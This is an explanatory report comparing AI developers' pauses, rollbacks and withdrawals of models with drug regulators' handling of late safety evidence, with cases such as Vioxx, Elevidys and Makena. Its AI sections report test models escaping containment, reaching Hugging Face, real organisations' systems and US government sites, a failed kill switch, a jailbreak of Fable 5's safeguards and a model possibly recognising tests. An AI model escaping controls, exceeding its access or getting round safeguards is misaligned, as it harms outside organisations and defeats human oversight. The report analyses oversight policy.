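The first alert came two weeks before the breach, which should have been enough time to respond, but the on-call staff had to judge an unfamiliar kind of behaviour, and the incident response leaders did not realise how significant it was. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight, about a system it expanded after the incident.

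The breach strengthens Mowshowitz's argument. OpenAI had received an early warning, investigated, fixed the specific weaknesses and carried on. The fix lasted about a day because the models kept attempting to get out. The breach also shows that limiting access to a model does not limit the harm it can do if it can reach other people's computers.

Stopping the model completely also took time. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found another copy still running and shut it down on 29 July. That was nine days after it stopped the tests, even though the model had no outside users.

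### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's models did not have to escape because, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, they accidentally had internet access at a stage of testing when they were not supposed to.

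*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that Anthropic went back over its records in July and August, reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and found three incidents. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Evidence can therefore be late because nobody has looked at it yet. A developer that keeps full records and searches them again when it learns of a new kind of failure may find earlier cases it missed.

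The same newspaper reports that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused some non-essential training. But in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* had reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

### Astra and the pauses in training

OpenAI was still dealing with the breach when it received worrying test results for Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach and that OpenAI did intend to release. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The results were in time for the decision on Astra's release, but late for the decisions about how securely to train and test it, since OpenAI's rules require safeguards while a Critical model is being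 developed. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for a firmer finding.

OpenAI also slowed training more widely. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. In the meantime, it ran smaller training jobs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

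OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the run had continued because staff were unsure. The monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes down, but Fortune (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning is not always an accurate guide to the model's motives.

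OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI gave two main kinds of evidence from tests of the model itself. In tests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built tests based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra did not try in any.

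This is a large improvement, but neither result alone would justify release. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the forbidden requests, and attackers can try as often as they like. The second set of tests found no failures, but this could be partly because Astra recognised that it was being tested. By the rule of three, 300 clean tests would also still allow a failure rate of 1 percent. OpenAI therefore added monitoring that can stop the model, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

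OpenAI soon had to pause training again, after a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment on 20 September. This time, monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

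OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government sites. It decided not to restart the affected run and to begin a new one with more training against such behaviour, which partly meets Mowshowitz's request. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports the company as saying that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

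### Has a developer withdrawn a widely used model because it was dangerous?

The closest case is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company released publicly on 9 June 2026 and withdrew three days later, after an order from the US government. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's side. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at hacking, but with much stronger safeguards. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of the safeguards, and Amazon warned the government. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

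The new evidence was about the safeguards, since Anthropic already knew what the underlying model could do. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same security flaws, and CIO Dive reports that a group of leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument. If they are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm. Anthropic also says the industry had no agreed way to judge how severe such a bypass was, so the government had no standard for deciding when to act.

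Anthropic and the government took 18 days to resolve the matter. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and government researchers tested it. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Fable 5 shows that a developer can withdraw a public model overnight because of fears about hacking, but it is not an example of a developer choosing to do so, and the danger that prompted the withdrawal is disputed. None of the other cases fits better. GPT-4o was widely used but had no dangerous capability, and the models OpenAI stopped for security reasons were not yet public.

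### What made a quick reversal possible?

| Case | Gate already passed | Time to act | What had to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | General release | Three days to the first fix, about five to a full rollback | Nothing, as users went back to the old version |
| Claude Opus 4 | General release, with extra safeguards | No reversal needed | That the model was below the threshold, before loosening safeguards |
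| Long-running model | Limited staff use | No dates published | That new safeguards caught most known failures and missed only minor ones |
| Hugging Face breach | Testing with safeguards off | 23 days from first alert to stopping the tests | That each piece of research met stricter security rules; the prototype stayed locked away |
| Astra | Training and internal testing | Within a day of the finding | That training was secure and the safeguards were good enough for release |
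| Fable 5 | General release | Same day as the government's order | That a new filter blocked the reported bypass |

In all these cases, the developer had kept the weights to itself and ran the model on computers it controlled or rented, so it could cut off access.

The speed of a reversal depended more on monitoring than on the number of users. OpenAI moved hundreds of millions of people back to an older model in about a day, because it knew what was wrong and had a replacement ready. It took much longer to stop a prototype that only its own staff used, because people did not understand the early alerts. Limited access makes a reversal easier, but it does not help developers notice that they need one.

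The number of users has more effect on how disruptive a reversal is. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration of technology and security companies that lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning, although Fable 5 had been public for only three days. After a year, hospitals, banks and software companies might have built essential services on it, and some might have no adequate substitute. No developer has yet had to decide in public whether to withdraw a model so widely relied on, but one that did would have a much stronger incentive to doubt the new evidence or to try a partial fix first.

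## How often do approved drugs prove more dangerous than their trials showed?

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied how often late evidence about a drug led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act. They followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 183 were conventional drugs and 39 were biologics (medicines derived from living things, such as antibodies). They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and official safety communications as postmarket safety events.

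Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the medicines, or 32 percent, had at least one event. There were 123 events in all: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, a newer study by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, found a lower share. Of 560 medicines approved from 2001 to 2019, 23.2 percent had at least one of the same kinds of event by the end of 2024. Some of these medicines had been on sale for only five years, which may explain part of the difference. The rate may also have fallen. The FDA acted within five years on 20.7 percent of the medicines it approved before late March 2008 and 14.4 percent of those it approved later, though that gap could be due to chance.

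Between a quarter and a third of new medicines turn out to have a risk serious enough for a prominent new warning. In both studies, only about one in 70 left the market because of such a risk.

### Why trials miss these harms

The FDA approves drugs based on pivotal trials, the main studies of whether a drug works and is acceptably safe. Most of these trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*.

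Suppose 1,000 patients join a trial and half take a placebo. If none of the 500 who take the drug has liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 6 in 1,000 by the rule of three. A trial of any size can also miss a harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. If a drug damages the heart only after a year of use, a six-month trial won't detect the damage.

Harms that resemble common illnesses are also hard to detect. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a heart attack each year without the drug, and 1.5 percent have one with it. In a six-month trial with 500 patients in each group, we would expect 2.5 heart attacks in the placebo group and 3.75 in the drug group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among a million patients, the same drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, but a doctor who saw one of them would have little reason to suspect the drug.

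Trials also leave out many of the people who will later take a drug, so even an accurate estimate of the risk to volunteers may be too low for other patients.

The FDA now approves drugs based on fewer trials than it used to. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that the average number of trials behind an approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69.4 percent of approvals rested on a single trial. Fewer trials do not necessarily mean fewer patients, since one large trial can include more people than three small ones. But a second trial helps show whether the first result was due to chance or bias, and without one, more of the checking has to happen after approval.

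### Hurried reviews or difficult drugs?

Downing and colleagues also asked which kinds of medicines had the most safety events. The table compares the rate of events for medicines with and without each feature, after adjustment for other differences.

| Feature at approval | Relative rate of safety events | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric illness | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
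| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biologic | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approval close to the review deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Review took less than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early signs that it will probably help, while research continues. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, told The Hospitalist that this result showed a potential danger to patients "when drug evaluation is persistently sped up". *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* summarises a study of 382 drugs that found a similar pattern. Drugs approved through faster routes had 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, compared with 0.68 for the others.

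These are associations, and speed may not be the cause, because nobody assigned drugs to fast or slow routes at random. The FDA grants accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses, and those drugs may have harsher side effects to begin with. It also requires more research on them after approval, which gives researchers more chances to find a problem.

The deadline result has two plausible explanations. FDA staff may rush as the target date for finishing a review approaches, or they may finish the easy cases early and spend all the available time on drugs they have doubts about. If the second explanation is right, moving the deadline would do little to make drugs safer.

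Some evidence supports the second explanation. The medicines with the quickest reviews had fewer than half as many events as the rest, which is hard to explain if speed itself is dangerous. Doernberg and colleagues found that, among 260 medicines approved after October 2013, those that spent more than 400 days in review, longer than usual, had their first safety action much sooner after approval than the rest. Neither finding rules out rushing, since reviewers can run short of time on a difficult drug. Fricker reported for the cancer news service ecancer that Downing and colleagues wanted more research on both speed and deadlines.

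Whichever explanation is right, an AI developer therefore has reason to monitor a model more closely when staff reach their decision just before the launch date.

### How long action takes after the first signal

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew in at least one country, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the harmful reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but for a quarter of them the delay was eight years or more.

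Doctors reported harms from newer drugs sooner after launch, but the wait between report and withdrawal was no shorter when a report came early. OpenAI had a similar problem before the Hugging Face breach, when its security tool raised an alarm in time but staff did not recognise how serious it was.

Withdrawals are delayed partly because the first evidence is often poor. In 71 percent of them, the best available evidence was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients and can seldom establish that the drug caused the harm. Regulators also reached different conclusions about the same drugs. Of the 462 drugs, 179 left the market in only one country.

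The figures probably make regulators look slower than they were. Onakpoya and colleagues included only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, and they measured the delay from a report that turned out to matter. At the time, regulators had to distinguish that report from false alarms. They may also have issued warnings years before the withdrawal.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how a regulator and a company can have strong evidence of harm and still take years to act. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and its main attraction was a lower risk of stomach damage than with older painkillers. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists it among the popular drugs that left the US market because they harmed the heart.

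The first strong signal came in March 2000 from a trial called VIGOR. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Those on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems but about four times as many heart attacks. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

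To produce a fourfold difference by itself, naproxen would have had to prevent three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But the trial recorded few heart attacks, so the true difference could have been well below fourfold, and some protective effect was plausible.

In April 2002, the FDA approved a new label that described the heart findings, and Merck kept selling the drug. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group, and patients took the drug for much longer than in a typical pivotal trial. Those on rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after VIGOR.

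Regulators and Merck knew in 2000 what they needed to find out, but they learned it later from a trial with another aim, while millions of people took the drug. They could probably have learned it sooner from a placebo-controlled trial designed for that purpose.

### Elevidys

The FDA and the company behind Elevidys, a gene therapy, disagreed about which patients the new evidence concerned. Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles. It uses a modified virus to deliver a gene for a shortened form of the protein that patients lack. Patients receive a single dose, so stopping shipments protects only those who have not yet been treated. According to NeurologyLive (2025), the FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023. By the following summer, it had traditional approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could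 not.

In March 2025, Sarepta Therapeutics, the manufacturer of Elevidys, disclosed that a patient had died after treatment, and in June it disclosed a second death (Pharmaceutical Technology, *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*). Both patients were boys who could not walk, and both died of acute liver failure. Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients like them while it discussed a new label with the FDA.

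On 17 July, the press reported a third death from liver failure. The patient was a 51-year-old man with a different muscle disease, who had taken an experimental Sarepta therapy based on the same type of virus. The next day, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, including those for patients who could walk. It regarded the three deaths as possible evidence about every therapy that used this type of virus, and halted trials of several of Sarepta's experimental therapies.

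Sarepta refused, saying there was no new or changed sign of danger in patients who could walk. In a letter the following day, Sarepta (2025) added that the man had received a different dose of a therapy made by a different process. It also said that it had told the FDA on 3 July that he had died. If so, the FDA had known about the death for two weeks when it made its request, which came a day after the public found out.

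Many patients' families feared losing the treatment. In its *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025), the patient organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD) called reports of a complete halt "profoundly upsetting", promised to protect access and asked both sides for more transparency. PPMD's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) cited the organisation's research showing that families would accept substantial risk for a therapy that might slow the disease. This is a good reason to leave some decisions to families, but they need to know the likely benefit as well as the risk. The FDA was still waiting for a trial to confirm any benefit for patients who could not walk.

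On 21 July, Sarepta (2025) announced a pause in all US shipments of Elevidys. A week later, the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, after concluding that the drug had not caused the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* described the reversal as puzzling, because the FDA had not addressed the three deaths that led to the pause.

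The FDA made its lasting decision in November, when it added a boxed warning about liver failure, ended the approval for patients who could not walk, and required Sarepta to monitor 200 patients for at least a year after treatment (FDA, 2025). This broadly followed Sarepta's own distinction between the two groups. The FDA's concern in July was still reasonable, because a lack of deaths among patients who can walk is less reassuring when fewer have been treated. The new label came about eight months after Sarepta disclosed the first death, but because Sarepta acted before the formal decision, the patients at greatest risk had stopped receiving the drug after about three months.

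Elevidys remained on the market, but its sales were declining by the following July (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

### Most late evidence changes how people use a drug

Of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted, 120 were warnings or communications that left the drug on sale. Regulators elsewhere also seldom withdraw drugs. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* reports that a third of alerts led to restrictions on use, and that only about 5 to 7 percent of the drugs concerned are withdrawn.

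Late evidence sometimes leads regulators to relax a drug's warnings. Among 37 targeted cancer drugs in *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, 14 gained at least one new boxed warning after approval, but four ended up with fewer boxed warnings than before.

Official withdrawals understate how many drugs leave the market partly because of their risks. Bindel and Seifert found that 166 drugs left the US market between 1955 and 2026, and that manufacturers discontinued 88 of them without an FDA ban. The manufacturers' reasons were often commercial, but safety sometimes contributed. A warning protects patients only if they and their doctors act on it, as the two years between rofecoxib's new label and its withdrawal suggest.

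An AI gate should likewise offer more choices than leaving a model alone or withdrawing it. A developer can turn off one function, restrict it to vetted users or monitor it more closely. If the developer prepares these options beforehand, staff can act on moderate evidence even when they might hesitate to shut down a service many people need.

### Counts of safety events also measure monitoring

A drug with many safety events may be unusually dangerous, or researchers may have studied it more closely than most. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs. For 13 of them, the studies that the FDA required to confirm the drug's benefit also had to examine safety. Twelve of those 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for safety data on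 the drugs that worried it most, but the researchers think that collecting the data also helped to uncover harms.

By contrast, Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases went much longer before their first safety action. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* quotes their explanation that problems are hard to detect when few people take a drug. A long record without warnings is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a rare-disease drug than for a common painkiller. Bindel and Seifert similarly note that popular drugs may appear among the removals partly because so many people took them.

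The total also depends on what researchers count. Mooghali and colleagues found safety actions for 69.2 percent of the cancer drugs they studied, while Fricker reports 21.4 percent for the cancer and blood drugs in Downing and colleagues' study. Much of the gap is because Mooghali and colleagues included ordinary additions to a label's list of warnings. Only 11.5 percent of the drugs they studied gained a new boxed warning.

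Counts of AI incidents also depend on how hard developers look for them. Anthropic had counted no cases of its models reaching real organisations' systems until it searched its old test records and found three. A regulator that compared developers only by the number of incidents they report would reward those that looked least.

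## How do drug regulators make approval depend on evidence still to come?

Regulators could find more of a drug's dangers before approval by demanding longer and larger trials, but patients who need the drug would have to wait. They often approve it earlier and require the company to produce more evidence afterwards. The table shows four such arrangements, which differ most in what happens when the evidence is late or disappointing.

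| Arrangement | What the regulator allows | What the company owes | If the evidence is late or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval (US) | Sale, based on an early sign of benefit | A trial to confirm the benefit | The drug stays on sale until the FDA or the company withdraws it |
| Required postmarketing study (US) | Ordinary sale | A study of a particular risk | The drug stays on sale unless the FDA acts |
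| Conditional authorisation (EU) | Sale for a year at a time | Fuller data by agreed dates | The authorisation ends unless the European Commission renews it |
| Predetermined change control plan (US) | Listed future changes to a medical device | A passed test for each change | The company cannot make the change under the plan |

### Accelerated approval

The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, which ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) describes as a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this is often tumour shrinkage, which researchers can measure much sooner than survival. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the expected benefit is real. The drug gets full approval if the trial confirms the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if it doesn't.

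The early evidence often comes from few patients. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 133 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that ended in either full approval or withdrawal. Half of them were based on data from 130 patients or fewer.

Most accelerated approvals later become full approvals. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2024, of which 189 became full approvals, 45 were withdrawn and 110 were still waiting for a result. Among those with a result, about one in five was withdrawn. That rate may be acceptable, since regulators who approve drugs early would be too cautious if they never made a mistake. But each mistake does more harm the longer it takes to discover, so the confirmatory trials need to finish on time.

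Many confirmatory trials are not finished on time. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the inspector general of the US health department, reports that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had a trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. These figures exclude trials that finished late. A 2023 study reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that about half of confirmatory studies were late.

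A company has little reason to finish its trial quickly, because it can sell the drug in the meantime. The inspector general estimated that public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion over four years on 18 drugs with overdue trials. Patients also have less reason to join a trial once the drug is on sale, since their doctor can prescribe it and the trial might give them a placebo.

### Makena

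Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long the process can take when the confirmatory trial fails. According to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023), the FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth prematurely. Fewer of the women who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. But the trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to find out.

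The first trial ended early, which was another reason to want a second. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate* reports that the researchers stopped it because an interim analysis showed a large enough benefit. Trials stopped for this reason tend to exaggerate a drug's effect, because researchers are more likely to stop when chance has made the results look good.

The results of the second trial came out in 2019, three years late. It had 1,708 participants in nine countries, and Makena did no better than the placebo:

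| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Serious problems in the newborn | 5.4% | 5.2% |

An advisory committee voted only nine to seven in favor of withdrawing Makena. There was a reasonable case for keeping the drug, at least for some patients. The first trial's planners had expected 37 percent of untreated women to give birth before 37 weeks, but in the second trial only 21.9 percent did. The women in the second trial were therefore probably at lower risk, and Makena might still have helped those at the highest risk. A later analysis that pooled several trials found some benefit for high-risk women, but it did not change the FDA's position.

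The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, as the law allowed, and it took place two years later. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023, the company agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for time to let current patients finish their treatment and to use up its stock. The FDA refused and ended the approval in April.

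Makena was on the market for 12 years. The FDA waited eight years for the evidence, then took nearly four more to act on it. Nobody had shown the drug was especially dangerous, which may have made the delay easier to tolerate, but patients were exposed to side effects for a benefit the evidence did not support.

### Starting the trial before approval

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. FDA Law Blog's *When is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) explains that the FDA can also set enrolment targets and milestones, and can withdraw the approval if the company does not pursue the trial diligently. Companies must report their progress every six months.

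The FDA applied the idea in March 2024, when it rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of problems with enrolment in the confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*. A Regeneron executive complained that companies did not know what "well underway" meant. The FDA answered with draft guidance in January 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025), the guidance treats a trial as under way if it has a realistic completion date, if the company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time, and if enrolment has begun. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

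Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data on cancer drugs, which took an average of three years to reach full approval if the confirmatory trial was already running and 4.9 years if it began later. Some of this gap may exist because well-organised companies both start trials early and finish them quickly. The rule also mostly confirms existing practice in cancer, where three-quarters of the 133 approvals mentioned above already had a trial running.

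An early start alone probably would not have saved much time with Makena. Its second trial began enrolling in 2009, two years before approval, and did not finish enrolling until 2018. Enrolment targets, with a real threat of withdrawing approval if they were missed, would probably have helped more.

Two experts who spoke to Craven disagreed about the reform. Joseph Ross, who worked on the study of postmarket safety events by Downing and colleagues, thought it would make delays like Makena's less likely. Daniel Aaron, a lawyer and doctor, said that the FDA had approved Makena on weak evidence because it wanted to help patients, and that nothing in the reform prevents it from doing so again. He added that the new withdrawal procedure is still lengthy. A later review by HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, gives some support to Aaron's first point. It found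 problems with three of 24 approvals, and the FDA had granted all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisory committees. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is delayed.

### Required studies and restricted use

Confirmatory trials test whether a drug works, but the main purpose of an AI gate is to determine whether a model is dangerous, so safety studies are a closer parallel. Since 2007, the FDA has had the power to require these studies after an ordinary approval. If there is reason to suspect a serious risk, it can order the company to investigate it and set a timetable.

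The case of Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, shows how little such an order may achieve. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that FDA experts argued against approval, partly because the company had supplied limited safety data. The FDA approved Tavneos in 2021 on condition that the company run a 300-patient safety study, which was supposed to measure risks including liver damage. By the autumn of 2025, the company had enrolled 21 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026, the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug.

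So the FDA learned of the danger while the study it had ordered was barely under way. But individual case reports can't show how common the damage is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. The study could have measured the rate.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. In a 2018 paper, Wallach, Egilman and colleagues examined the studies that the FDA had required for drugs approved from 2009 to 2012. They found that the public descriptions often lacked basic details of a study's design or progress, and that companies published many results late or not at all. A regulator that relies on promised evidence should therefore at least publish what evidence each company must provide, when it is due and how much has arrived.

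The 2007 law also lets the FDA restrict how people use a risky drug. The agency can require doctors to take special training, allow only certified pharmacies to supply the drug, or make patients have regular tests. Clozapine, an antipsychotic, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so for years the FDA allowed only certified pharmacies to supply it, and only to patients who were having regular blood tests. In 2025, the FDA decided that these restrictions were no longer necessary and ended them.

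Restrictions of this kind protect patients from the first day, even if a later study is delayed. They also burden everyone who uses the drug, so regulators need to check that the restrictions work. In 2013, the inspector general found that the FDA lacked the data to judge whether its programmes were making drugs safer.

### Approval that runs out

In the European Union, a company can get a conditional marketing authorisation for a drug that addresses an unmet medical need, if the benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk of incomplete data. The company must supply the missing data by agreed dates. The authorisation lasts one year, after which the company has to apply to renew it. When the data are complete and favourable, the drug can move to a standard authorisation.

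To remove Makena from the market, the FDA had to build a case and defend it at a hearing. European regulators instead review every conditionally authorised drug once a year, and the company has to show why the authorisation should continue.

In practice, the difference can be small. In 2014, the European Commission gave conditional authorisation to Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease that Elevidys treats. Two later trials did not clearly confirm its benefit, but the Commission kept renewing the authorisation. The European regulator's expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. The company contested this, and the authorisation stayed in force because it remains valid while the Commission considers a renewal. The Commission refused to renew it in March 2025. By then, Translarna had been on sale for nearly 11 years, almost as long as Makena.

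An expiry date forces regulators to look at the evidence again, but it does not make them willing to take a drug away from patients who have no alternative. The expiry date would have more effect if the authorisation lapsed while a dispute continued, but then a company with a good drug would lose its authorisation if the regulator was slow to decide.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators face a problem closer to AI's, because manufacturers keep updating software after approval. Reviewing every update would delay useful improvements for patients, but without any review the product could gradually become different from the one approved.

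Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including which data it will use, how it will retrain the software and what score the new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and combined.

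Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan covers retraining on new images every three months and supporting one more make of X-ray machine. Each new version must find at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs in a set of images that the company never uses for training, with no more false alarms than before. Only versions that meet both requirements can go to hospitals without another FDA review. If the company wants the software to look for lung cancer as well, that new use needs its own review, however well the software does it. The company also generally needs a review to change the plan itself, including to lower the 92 percent requirement after a bad result.

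Under this arrangement, a company that is slow to produce evidence delays only its own update, and patients keep using the version the FDA has already approved. The plan does not protect them from a fault in that original version, and it covers only changes the manufacturer thought of in advance. It also has a much shorter track record than the other three arrangements.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

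In 2026, several US politicians and officials proposed approval schemes for AI. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested releasing new models only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed in June was much weaker. It created a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to Urwin's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (2026). An article in the law journal Just Security argued that the order nevertheless laid the foundation for a compulsory scheme by setting up a government benchmark to measure when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous.

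Sriram Krishnan, then a departing White House adviser, ruled out a compulsory scheme in July. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports his objection that developers would need a team of lawyers to release a model, which would slow progress. Weeks earlier, the government had made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. It had in effect shown that it could order a recall, while declining to set the standard of evidence that would normally come with an approval.

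Later in July, the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with help from the industry, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). It would be modeled on Finra, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft law that would let the federal government stop a release. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026).

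The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on advanced AI and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology develops. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

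### How well does the drug model fit?

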